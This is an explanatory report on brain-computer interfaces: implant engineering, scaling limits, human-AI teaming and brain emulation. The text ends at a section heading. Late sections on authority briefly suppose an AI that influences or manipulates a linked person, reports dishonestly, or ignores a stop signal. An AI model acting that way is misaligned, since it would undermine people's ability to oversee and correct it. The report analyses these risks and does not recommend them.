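With a link that recorded and decoded perfectly and without delay, someone who now writes at 1.5 bits per second through an implant could reach a typist's 10, nearly seven times as fast. An expert typist would get a smaller speedup, up to fivefold if the true limit on deliberate choice is near 50 bits per second and almost none if it is near 10.

Removing delay would help even if the bit rate stayed the same. In a Paradromics demonstration, a video game that plays smoothly with no added delay becomes clumsy at 200 milliseconds and unplayable at 500. The link could also pick up signals that the user never chose to send, such as tiredness or the sense of having made a mistake. An AI could use these to guess what the user wants, so the user would have to spell out less and could achieve more with the same number of deliberate choices.

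People would still be slow to absorb an AI's findings. A 100,000-word report has about 500,000 characters, which take three to five hours to read at 28 to 45 characters a second. Sending the text straight to the visual cortex would save little time if comprehension, rather than eyesight, limits reading speed. A brain link could avoid this limit only by writing knowledge directly into memory, and none of the measurements so far shows whether that is possible.

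Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than 4 gigabytes. A superintelligence could send that much over a 100-megabit home connection in about five minutes. At 45 bits per second, the top of the reading range, a person would need 22 years to take it in.

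## What brain implants can do and what limits them

Engineers have made much more progress in reading signals from the brain than in sending signals into it. Most brain-computer interfaces now in human trials only read signals, and the devices that send signals in produce simple sensations, such as sounds, spots of light or touch. To write knowledge into someone's memory, a device would have to send very precise signals.

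### From a spike to a moving cursor

When a neuron fires, it slightly changes the voltage in the fluid around it. An electrode right beside the cell picks up a change of 0.1 to 1 millivolt. According to *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013), this signal shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with every 28 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) of distance. Beyond about 130 micrometers, roughly the width of two human hairs, background noise hides it.

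Electronics amplify the signal and convert it into numbers. Software records a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, then counts the spikes on each channel over a fraction of a second. A decoder turns those counts into a command. A simple decoder for moving a cursor sideways uses a weighted sum:

speed = w₁(r₁ − b₁) + w₂(r₂ − b₂) + …

Here r is the current firing rate on a channel, b is its usual rate and w is its weight. Suppose channel 1 usually picks up 20 spikes a second and has a weight of 2, while channel 2 usually picks up 30 and has a weight of −1. If the rates change to 35 and 25, the cursor moves right at 2 × 15 + (−1) × (−5) = 35 pixels a second. To find the weights, engineers ask the user to imagine following a moving target, and software compares the neural activity with the target's motion. The decoder needs to be only roughly right, because the user can see the cursor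 and correct its path.

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, according to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026). A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, which plans and directs voluntary movement, and the implant sends signals wirelessly to a decoder. Paralyzed people can use it because their motor cortex still becomes active when they try to move. But a decoder trained on attempted hand movements can't reveal the user's political opinions.

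### Ways to reach neurons

Engineers can get a clearer signal by moving closer to the neurons, but this usually does more harm.

| Method | Reach | Precision | Main harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating threads | A small patch, a few millimeters deep | Single neurons | Open surgery, tissue damage, scarring |
| Surface array | The cortex just under the array | Mostly groups of neurons | Open surgery, but nothing pierces the brain |
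| Blood-vessel device | Areas next to large vessels | Large groups of neurons | Possible clots or vessel damage |
| Ultrasound | Potentially most of the brain | Small blocks of tissue | Depends on whether it needs surgery or gene therapy |
| Grafted neurons | Wherever their fibers grow | Potentially single synapses | Surgery, immune rejection, unwanted growth |

Precision Neuroscience makes an array with 1,024 electrodes, as many as the N1, on a film thinner than a hair. It can stimulate as well as record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it for surgeons to use for up to 30 days to map a patient's brain activity, as Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Faces New FDA-Approved Rival In Precision Neuroscience* reports. Because the array sits on the brain's surface, its electrodes are farther from most neurons than the N1's are.

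Doctors can implant Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube, without opening the skull. They insert it through the jugular vein and guide it to a blood vessel over the motor cortex. Grafting neurons is the least tested method. Science Corporation has put neurons on a device so that they can grow connections into the brain, but its published tests were in mice.

### Results in people

Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The FDA had rejected an earlier application for human trials. Employees cited in Geeki's *FDA dă undă verde pentru testarea Neuralink pe oameni* said the agency was worried about the battery, the implant's threads migrating through the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. Axios' *How Elon Musk's Neuralink brain chip got approval for a human trial* (2024) cites records showing that Neuralink had killed about 1,500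 animals in its research since 2018, and complaints from staff that rushed tests had caused needless deaths.

Weeks after Neuralink's first operation, several electrode threads came out of patient Noland Arbaugh's brain, and he lost control of the cursor. Neuralink restored it by changing its decoding algorithm, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Software can therefore make up for some lost electrodes, at least for a task as simple as moving a cursor. Neuralink says its second participant avoided the problem with the threads, R&D World reports.

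By September 2025, 12 people had used Neuralink's implant for more than 15,000 hours over a combined 2,000 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Expands Human Trials As 12 Patients Clock 15,000 Hours*. That averages about seven and a half hours a day, which suggests that they find it useful. Neuralink says it now has more than 30 participants in the United States, Canada and Britain. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* confirms seven of them.

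On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is designed to support an application to sell a device. According to the announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), LINK is the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface (BCI) in the United States. The participants will have severe paralysis from ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Neuralink will test whether the implant lets them control digital devices well enough to live more independently, and whether it stays safe and reliable.

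Digi24's *Neuralink, undă verde în SUA pentru implantarea unui cip în creier*, which relays a Newsweek report, stresses that US permission for a trial of Neuralink's brain implant is not approval of the implant. The announcement did not give the trial's size or length. Even a successful trial would not show that surgery is worthwhile for healthy people, who can already control a computer by hand.

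Ten people in the United States and Australia received Synchron's first device and used it to send messages, browse the web and shop. This year the company began trials of a wireless version with fewer electrodes, but it has paused them. Infobae, citing a WIRED investigation, reports that Synchron blames the lead that carries signals from the implant to its electronics. The company says it chose to pause the trials itself and found no safety problem.

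China has gone further than the United States in allowing sales. In March 2026 its medical-device regulator approved Neuracle's NEO implant for some people with spinal cord injuries. NEO has eight electrodes, which lie on the membrane around the brain, and it lets users control a robotic glove that helps them grasp objects. It is a much less ambitious design than the N1, which has far more electrodes.

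Much of the evidence about Neuralink's users comes from the company. Academic groups have published more in peer-reviewed journals, including the handwriting and speech trials behind some of the transfer rates in the previous section. In 2023 the BrainGate group reported on 14 people who had penetrating electrodes for a combined 12,203 days. They had 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious, but none caused death or a permanent increase in disability. Synchron's peer-reviewed study of four people also found no death or lasting disability caused by the device over one year.

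These results are encouraging for people with severe paralysis, but the groups are too small to rule out serious risks. If none of 14 people suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as 19 percent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). Healthy people considering an implant would need much stronger evidence.

### Sending sensations into the brain

To stimulate the brain, a device passes a brief pulse of current through an electrode. The pulse changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons, which makes some of them fire. A second pulse in the opposite direction prevents a harmful buildup of charge. Engineers can choose the electrode and the pulse's strength and timing, but one pulse usually makes many neurons fire together. It can also excite nerve fibers from distant cells.

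The cochlear implant shows how much the brain can do with a crude signal. A processor divides sound into frequency bands, and up to 22 electrodes in the inner ear stimulate a nerve that has about 30,000 fibers. Many users can follow speech in a quiet room, although music and noisy places remain difficult. Robert Shannon and colleagues helped explain this in 1995 by finding that people with normal hearing could understand speech reduced to as few as three or four bands. The implant's position also helps, because the inner ear arranges pitches in order and the rest of the hearing system interprets the signal.

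Vision needs more detail. The Argus II, a retinal implant, had 60 electrodes, and the best visual acuity reported in its trial was 20/1,260. A person with that acuity must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 1,260 feet. The US threshold for legal blindness is 20/200, so even the best user remained legally blind. Even so, some users could locate doors or read very large letters.

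A newer retinal implant, PRIMA, has 378 light-sensitive pixels. In a trial published in 2025, 38 people with advanced macular degeneration received it. Of the 32 tested after a year, 26 could read at least two more lines on an eye chart, using glasses that magnified the image. PRIMA depends on surviving cells in the retina, so it would not help someone whose optic nerve no longer worked.

Implants in the visual cortex could bypass the eye. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported on a blind woman who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. Stimulation made her see spots of light, and she could recognize some letters made from them. Michael Beauchamp's team stimulated electrodes one after another, as if tracing a letter on the brain, and participants recognized up to 86 shapes a minute. These experiments use the visual cortex's own map, in which neighboring places correspond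 to neighboring points in the visual field, but nobody has found a similar map for the facts in a scientific paper.

### Improving a memory is not inserting one

Several teams have tried to improve memory in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) asked 25 patients to memorize lists of words while software learned which patterns of brain activity preceded forgetting. When such a pattern appeared, a device stimulated the side of the temporal lobe. Patients recalled about 15 percent more words than without stimulation.

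Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) modeled how signals pass between two parts of the hippocampus, a structure that helps form memories. They then stimulated the hippocampus in eight patients with patterns based on each patient's own successful recalls. Performance on picture-memory tests improved by 35 to 37 percent. But in a 2016 study of 49 patients, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found that stimulating the hippocampus or a neighboring region made memory worse.

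The positive results come from small groups of patients with epilepsy, so they may not apply to healthy people. The stimulation helped patients store or retrieve memories of things they had seen, but it did not teach them words they had not seen.

Experiments on mice have come closer to creating a memory. In 2019 Gisella Vetere and colleagues stimulated the cells that respond to a particular smell, together with a pathway that signals something pleasant or unpleasant. The mice later sought out or avoided the real smell, although they had never encountered it. This worked because the researchers knew which cells detected the smell, had genetically modified those cells to respond to light, and only needed to link them to "good" or "bad".

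An ordinary fact is much harder to insert. A computer file has a location and a standard format, so another computer can copy it without interpreting its contents. Knowledge in the brain depends on the strengths of many synapses, each of which may contribute to many other memories. To make someone know that a museum is on 53rd Street, a device would have to find that person's representations of the museum and the street and link them. An electrode mainly makes neurons fire, so it could strengthen synapses only indirectly. It would have to strengthen the right ones without disturbing others, and the right ones would be different in every brain.

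### Heat, space and data

Marblestone and colleagues calculated what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second. A mouse has about 75 million neurons in less than half a cubic centimeter of brain. They assumed a device should displace no more than 1 percent of the brain, although nobody has established the safe limit. Current software can distinguish perhaps ten neurons per electrode, so the mouse would need about 7.5 million electrodes. The wires would fit if each had a radius of about 0.2 micrometers.

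Under the same assumptions, a human brain would need 8.6 billion electrodes. If the wires grew longer in proportion to the brain, they would average about 57 millimeters in length, with a radius of 0.09 micrometers. Their combined length would be about 490,000 kilometers, more than the distance to the Moon. If each thread carried 16 electrodes, as the N1's do, a robot inserting one thread a second would need 17 years. Damaging too many blood vessels along the way could also cause a stroke.

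Scar tissue limits how long electrodes last. The brain surrounds an implant with cells that can separate it from the neurons and weaken its signals. Marblestone and colleagues cite electrodes that still worked after 18 months in monkeys and another design that lasted up to four months in rats. The electrodes' shape and placement seem to matter, so scarring may be partly an engineering problem.

Heat is another limit. Brain tissue can tolerate a rise of about 2 °C for hours, which in a mouse allows roughly 40 milliwatts of extra power. Even simple amplifiers for 7.5 million electrodes would use about 500 milliwatts, and realistic ones would use six to ten times as much. Amplifiers with smaller transistors would still need a minimum current to keep thermal noise below the signal. Moving the amplifiers outside the skull avoids heating the brain, but then every electrode needs a connection through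 the skull.

Sending the data out by radio is also difficult. One bit per neuron per millisecond comes to 75 gigabits a second for the mouse, which Marblestone and colleagues round up to 100. The minimum power for one radio channel, ignoring losses in tissue, is

P = kT × B × (2^(R/B) − 1)

where kT is the thermal energy from Landauer's limit, B is the bandwidth in hertz and R is the data rate. With 4 gigahertz of bandwidth, sending 100 gigabits a second takes only about half a milliwatt. With 3 gigahertz it takes 140 milliwatts, and with 2 gigahertz almost 10 kilowatts. More bandwidth requires higher frequencies, which brain tissue absorbs more strongly. Infrared light or ultrasound could carry more data, because many transmitters could work side by side.

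Compression would reduce the amount of data an implant has to send. A full recording at 10 bits per sample and 10,000 samples a second produces 100,000 bits per second per channel. If a neuron fires five times a second, sending a 20-bit time stamp for each spike takes 100 bits per second. Electronics have improved since these calculations were made in 2013, but the calculations show why engineers cannot simply put a million copies of an existing implant into one head.

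### How long the scaling could take

Marblestone and colleagues report that the number of neurons researchers could record at once with wired electrodes had doubled every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 1,000 channels to 86 billion would take 26.4 doublings, or 185 years. The table also shows easier targets, including one channel for each of the 300 million modules that Kurzweil thinks the neocortex contains.

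| Target | Channels needed | Doublings from 1,000 | Years at seven per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron, one per channel | 86 billion | 26.4 | 185 |
| Every neuron, ten per channel | 8.6 billion | 23.0 | 161 |
| Every neuron, 100 per channel | 860 million | 19.7 | 138 |
| One channel per neocortical module | 300 million | 18.2 | 127 |

An electrode can record from roughly 100 neurons at most, because the spikes of more neurons would often overlap. To give every neuron its own channel by 2045, the number of channels would have to double about every eight and a half months. Neuralink's N1 implant has had 1,024 electrodes since its first human use in 2024, so the company's growth has come from treating more people.

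This forecast is weak because a new method could break the trend. An implant can also be useful without recording every neuron, since people already control cursors with a thousand channels or fewer. But Kurzweil's virtual neurons would need a far closer connection to the brain than cursor control does, and the electrode trend gives no reason to expect one in the 2030s.

### Kurzweil's nanorobots

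Kurzweil proposes solving the wiring problem by sending robots through the blood. The most detailed design is in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019), by Nuno Martins, the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas and colleagues. They propose three kinds of robot, which would settle in neurons, at synapses and in the supporting cells called glia. The robots would pass signals to optical fibers inside the body, and the system would send up to 6 × 10¹⁶ bits per second to a cloud computer.

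Blood vessels are a sensible route for brain implants. Capillaries lie about 73 micrometers apart in the figures Marblestone and colleagues use, so a device inside one could often be close enough to detect a neuron's spikes. But an average capillary is only 8 micrometers wide, and the smallest working radio chips they cite were 50 micrometers across. A robot that got stuck would block blood flow, and with billions of robots this could happen many times.

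The energy needed to handle 6 × 10¹⁶ bits a second shows the gap between what is physically possible and what is technically feasible. At 40 kT per bit, which is ambitious but physically realistic, it would take about 0.01 watts. Ordinary digital circuits in 2013 used about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, so even one operation per bit would take 60 watts, three times the power the brain uses. At the efficiency of the commercial radio tags of the time, handling the same data would take almost 5 megawatts.

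Nobody has built any of the three robots, but some simpler components exist. Researchers have injected magnetic particles into mice and used them to alter brain activity. In 2025 a team led by Deblina Sarkar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached microscopic solar cells to immune cells and injected them into mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where infrared light powered them to stimulate neurons. This is progress toward implants without surgery, but the devices cannot record spikes, communicate with a cloud computer or control where they go. The robots that Martins and colleagues describe would need to do all three.

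### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Merge Labs aims to reach many neurons without putting electrodes in the brain. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 15, 2026), OpenAI said it was joining the company's first major funding round and would work with it on AI models for research. Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that Bloomberg put the round at $252 million and TechCrunch at $250 million.

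The founders described their first plan in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Proteins inside neurons would change in response to the cells' activity, and an ultrasound device would detect the changes. The device might first sit on the membrane around the brain and later move outside the head. Co-founder Sumner Norman says ultrasound can image most of the brain at a resolution of about 100 micrometers.

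That would cover far more of the brain than threads do, but with less precision. At the density of mouse cortex, a cube 100 micrometers wide contains about 90 neurons, so their signals would blend together unless the proteins helped separate them. Distinguishing single cells directly would take ultrasound of about 100 megahertz, which would lose power 100,000-fold with each centimeter of brain tissue it passed through.

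The skull is a bigger obstacle. Sound with a wavelength of 100 micrometers has a frequency of about 15 megahertz. By the absorption figure Marblestone and colleagues give, half a centimeter of bone would cut the sound's power by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. At 1 megahertz, the power would fall only about 13-fold, but the wavelength would be 1.5 millimeters, and a cube that wide would contain about 300,000 neurons at the same density. So a device under the skull is much more plausible than a headset with the same resolution.

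Ultrasound might also write signals to the brain. A researcher interviewed by The Transmitter described putting a protein called hsTRPA1 into neurons, after which ultrasound made them fire within a few milliseconds. But according to Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms*, the protein has to reach only the right cells, and its response time limits how precisely the device can control them. Even with perfect control of firing, researchers would still need to know which neurons to activate.

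Merge Labs has not said how it would get its proteins into the brain. Gene therapy is the likely method, but Core Memory reports that no current therapy could spread widely enough and that a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'* says the technology will take decades.

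## Whether a linked human would add anything to a superintelligence

Suppose engineers solved these problems and gave people a safe, fast link to a superintelligent AI. Advocates say this would let people keep up with AI, which could mean matching its ability, keeping authority over it, or sharing in what it produces. To match its ability, a linked person and AI must do at least as well as the same AI working alone. To keep authority, the person needs the AI to do what they decide. A person can share in what the AI produces without contributing anything.

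### Bostrom's objections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of the medical risks. In a study he cited, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Healthy people would want a large gain in return for such risks, and Bostrom thought they could get most of the benefits, such as internet access, by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body.

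He also argued that getting data into the brain is the easy part. The eyes already take in far more than people can act on, and the visual cortex specializes in finding meaning in it. A faster input would do little to improve thinking unless the rest of the brain could make sense of the extra data. An implant that removed that limit would have to take over the work of almost the whole brain. Such a device would itself be a human-level AI, and it would work just as well outside the skull. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, notes that transferring thoughts directly would also be difficult because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

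Bostrom's argument is weaker in two places. People's output is far slower than their input, so a better output channel could still help. In his last step, he also overlooks a possible period when machines can do some of the brain's work but not all of it. A hybrid could then outperform a person or an AI alone. However, that period would be ending by the time AI far exceeded people at nearly all intellectual work, which is when advocates most want the link.

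### How much a person would slow the AI down

Suppose a project would take a person 1,000 hours. A share *f* of the work needs the person, and an AI does the rest *s* times faster. Together they work faster than the person alone by a factor of

1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

If *f* is 1 percent and *s* is 1,000, the person spends 10 hours on their share and the AI spends 0.99 hours on the rest. They finish in about 11 hours, 91 times as fast as the person alone. An AI that could do every step itself would finish in one hour.

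| Share that needs the person | Speed-up if s = 1,000 | Speed-up if s = 1,000,000 | Ceiling (1/f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 1 percent | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 2 | 2 |

As the AI gets faster, its part of the work takes almost no time, but the person's part takes as long as before. If the person's part originally took a fraction f of the total time, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/f. When f is 1 percent, making the AI a thousand times faster makes the whole job 91 times faster, and making it a million times faster raises that to just under 100.

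A brain link could help by speeding up the person's share of the work. A fivefold speedup, the most an expert typist could gain under the earlier estimates of human throughput, would shorten the project from 11 hours to about three. But the easiest way to speed up the pair is to give the person less to do. Cutting the human share to 0.1 percent would shorten the project to two hours without surgery.

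The calculation assumes that the AI waits while the person decides. It could instead prepare for the person's likely answers or work on other projects, but it still couldn't finish a project before the person finished their part of it. The formula also measures only time, and an 11-hour project might be worth the wait if the person improved the result.

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, proposes measuring the mismatch between people and machines with an "embodiment factor", which is an entity's computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. He estimates very roughly that a person performs 10¹⁸ operations and communicates 100 bits per second, a ratio of 10¹⁶. A desktop computer performs about 10¹⁰ operations and communicates about 10⁹ bits per second, a ratio of 10. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels. Using Carlsmith's best guess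 for the brain and 10 bits per second for human throughput would lower the human ratio to 10¹⁴, still far above the computer's.

On Lawrence's figures, a person would need a link of 10¹⁷ bits per second to match the computer's ratio. Even the nanorobot system that Martins and colleagues proposed would carry slightly less than that. The ratio doesn't show that people have a vast supply of thoughts they can't get out, because it counts all of the brain's computing, including the work of seeing and keeping balance, and doesn't measure how much of it anyone would want to send. Lawrence also suggests that an entity able to share all its thoughts would arguably no longer be distinct from those it shared them with, and could be thought of as "merely a sensor", so a link that fast might not leave a separate person to keep up with the AI.

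### What chess players found

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outplay them. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs and mixed teams known as centaurs. Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that centaurs consistently came first, although programs were already superhuman. This may slightly overstate their record, because the winners include an entry from the chess supercomputer Hydra. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first tournament through their skill with chess software.

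The advantage doesn't seem to have lasted. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine came first and the best centaur came third. A single tournament proves little, but correspondence chess, where players may use engines and spend days on a move, has also changed. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) describes a world championship final that took more than two years and produced one decisive result in 120 games, not counting forfeits and a clerical error.

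The winner, Jon Edwards, used to beat opponents by finding moves that their engines missed. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that people's main remaining hope may be to exploit small advantages through long-term maneuvering. In one game from that final, he needed 37 moves to make his opponent advance a single pawn, and the game still ended in a draw. Draws leave little room for a stronger human to make a difference, but they aren't direct evidence that people add nothing, since both sides have engines and perfect play may always lead to a draw.

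Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to study why a weaker partner might stop helping. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" program chose between them. The pairs played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

When the two partners were of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40 percent of the points and Leela alone scored 35 percent. A strong chess engine acting as manager raised the team's score to as much as 50 percent. A manager that had learned from game results which partner to trust in each position reached 54 percent. With an "oracle" that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue the game, the team scored 80 percent.

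The researchers then gave Maia stronger partners. Both realistic managers still helped when the gap was fairly small, but neither did in the two more unequal teams. The oracle showed that Maia had useful moves to offer even in those teams. So a weaker partner may have something to contribute that nobody can reliably identify. The programs could not discuss positions with each other, so the results may not apply to people who can ask an AI to explain itself.

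### When people and AI do better together

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) points out that showing AI helps people play better chess doesn't show that people help the AI. This distinction also matters outside chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyze the papers. The effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary.

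| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people performed better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the stronger partner alone. Results varied widely between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, when the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

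One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis shows how this can happen. People used an equally accurate AI for two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones overruled the AI at the wrong times. A person linked to a superintelligence would usually have the same trouble knowing when to overrule it.

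Teams of people and AI could still be useful. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, but it might be better to give each partner the tasks it does best. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, though they warn that the division may not have caused the improvement and that their automated methods need larger independent checks. We can't tell from either analysis what would happen with a superintelligence or a brain link. But if work were divided by ability, people would have less to do as AI improved.

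A person can also help by catching mistakes the AI misses, but only if their judgments are reasonably independent of the AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people and AI may make the same errors because they rely on the same literature and assumptions. A link that put the AI's conclusions straight into someone's head could make shared errors more likely.

### Goals, judgment and consent

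Advocates' better reply is that people would supply the goals. In an example from an interview published by the University of Pennsylvania, a surgeon might say "There's the tumor, take it out" and leave the operation to machines. Choosing a goal takes only a few bits of information, and the choice can determine everything the AI does next. The experiments on human-AI teams don't count against this reply, because researchers had already decided what counted as success. An AI may know better than a patient how to remove a tumor, but the patient has the right to decide whether to have the operation.

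This is a good reason to keep people in charge, but it does little to justify giving them implants, because a person can speak or type a goal that takes so few bits. Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* acknowledges that voice interfaces might be preferable to implants if the estimate of 10 bits per second is right, though it disputes the estimate. Someone who can't speak or move has a much stronger case for an implant.

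The harder part of authority is knowing what to approve. A person can approve a 100,000-word plan with one bit, but they need hours to read it. If an AI made a million decisions a day, a person reviewing one per second for eight hours would get through 28,800, less than 3 percent. They could ask to see only the important ones, but then they would depend on the AI to identify them. Faster output from the brain would not help with any of this.

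People also need to stay good enough at the work to notice errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discusses a 2025 study of experienced doctors who had started using AI in colonoscopies. Before they started, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent. The study covered only 19 doctors, and differences between the patients before and after could explain the fall, so the result is only a reason to watch for lost skills.

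A brain link might help a person stop an AI more quickly, perhaps by detecting their alarm before they can speak. If the AI worked 1,000 times as fast as a person, stopping it half a second sooner would prevent about eight minutes of work at human speed. That could matter in an emergency, but only if the person had noticed the problem and the AI obeyed the signal.

### Who would be steering whom

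The AI can also influence the person. Lawrence gives the name "System Zero" to algorithms that learn what people click on and adjust what they see, usually without their noticing. He thinks such systems serve what people want in the moment but not what they aspire to. He says the systems need only a lot of data about behavior, not an understanding of human motives. They already work through a screen, so avoiding implants would not prevent this kind of influence.

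A two-way link would let the AI observe reactions that a person would normally keep private, and its suggestions might feel like the person's own ideas. Lawrence argues that people keep some freedom of action because some of their motives are known only to themselves. A link could take away that freedom even if nobody intended to manipulate the person.

The AI would also have to decide which thoughts were instructions. A 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation notes that the AI would need to filter out fleeting thoughts and unconscious biases. Suppose someone feels a flash of anger at a colleague while deciding whom to promote. An AI that ignores the anger may serve the person better, but it has also judged what they really want. Asking them to confirm that judgment would make the link slower.

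Authority therefore depends mostly on whether the AI reports honestly, follows instructions and lets people stop it. These are problems of how the AI is designed and who controls it, which an implant doesn't solve. People could direct an AI that was reliable in these ways from a keyboard, and connecting their brains to one that wasn't would give it another way to influence them.

### Sharing the benefits or replacing the slow part

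Sharing in what AI produces requires even less from the human brain. A patient can benefit from an AI-designed drug without understanding how it works, just as most patients do with drugs that people designed. Whether they get the drug depends on its price and on who owns the AI. A link might itself benefit someone who wants to see again or have new kinds of experience, but it would not entitle them to anything else the AI produces.

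Matching a superintelligence's ability is the aim that seems to require merging, but a link alone is unlikely to achieve it because the biological brain would still be slow. Trent McConaghy advocates faster development of brain-computer interfaces, a program called "bci/acc". In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he says he expects the silicon part of a linked mind to start out weaker than the brain, overtake it as bandwidth grows, and eventually replace it under pressure from the market and from AI risk. He says the result would still be the same person. If he is right that this pressure leads to replacement, the link would be temporary, and people who want to match AI would have to replace their neurons with faster hardware or copy their brains into computers.

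## Copying the brain into a computer

A brain copied into a computer could think faster than a biological one. In the earlier example of a 1,000-hour project, a person working with the AI would finish in two hours instead of 11 if their emulated brain ran ten times as fast. An AI could also connect to the copy without electrodes, because the computer would hold the state of every neuron in its memory. The AI would still have to work out which of those states to change to give the copy a new idea.

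To copy a brain, engineers need a connectome, a map of that brain's neurons and the synapses between them. They also need the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. They would have to map each person's brain separately, but many of the rules are probably the same in everyone.

### Why a map is not enough

The same wiring can make a neuron fire or not, depending on whether its synapses raise or lower its voltage. Suppose a scan shows that neuron C receives ten synapses from neuron A and five from neuron B. Suppose also that C fires when its voltage rises by 10 millivolts. If every synapse adds 1 millivolt, A and B together raise the voltage by 15 millivolts and C fires. If B's synapses each subtract 1 millivolt instead, the voltage rises by only 5 millivolts and C does not fire.

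*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how this problem has held back work on *C. elegans*, a millimeter-long worm with 300 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, but by 2025 nobody had turned it into a full emulation. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in living worms and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. Signals often went where the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with.

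The rules for how synapses change are harder to learn than the rules for how neurons fire. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, but synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days. A copy with only the firing rules might hold a conversation but remember nothing of it the next day. Researchers cannot map every synapse in a brain both before and after it learns something, because the mapping requires killing the animal and slicing or chemically treating its brain.

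### The minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up, while an emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

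Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as covering the whole brain if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. Their table of requirements for a minimal emulation also calls for these features:

- a complete connectome with verified synapses
- diverse cell types, possibly including cells other than neurons
- neurons modeled in several parts, or compartments
- interacting systems of chemical signals that adjust how neurons behave
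- connections that can grow and disappear

A model that met this standard would only be a candidate, and researchers would have to measure separately how closely it matched a real brain. Max Schons, one of the report's authors, gives a similar but shorter list of components and says that no existing model has all of them (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*).

### From worms to mice

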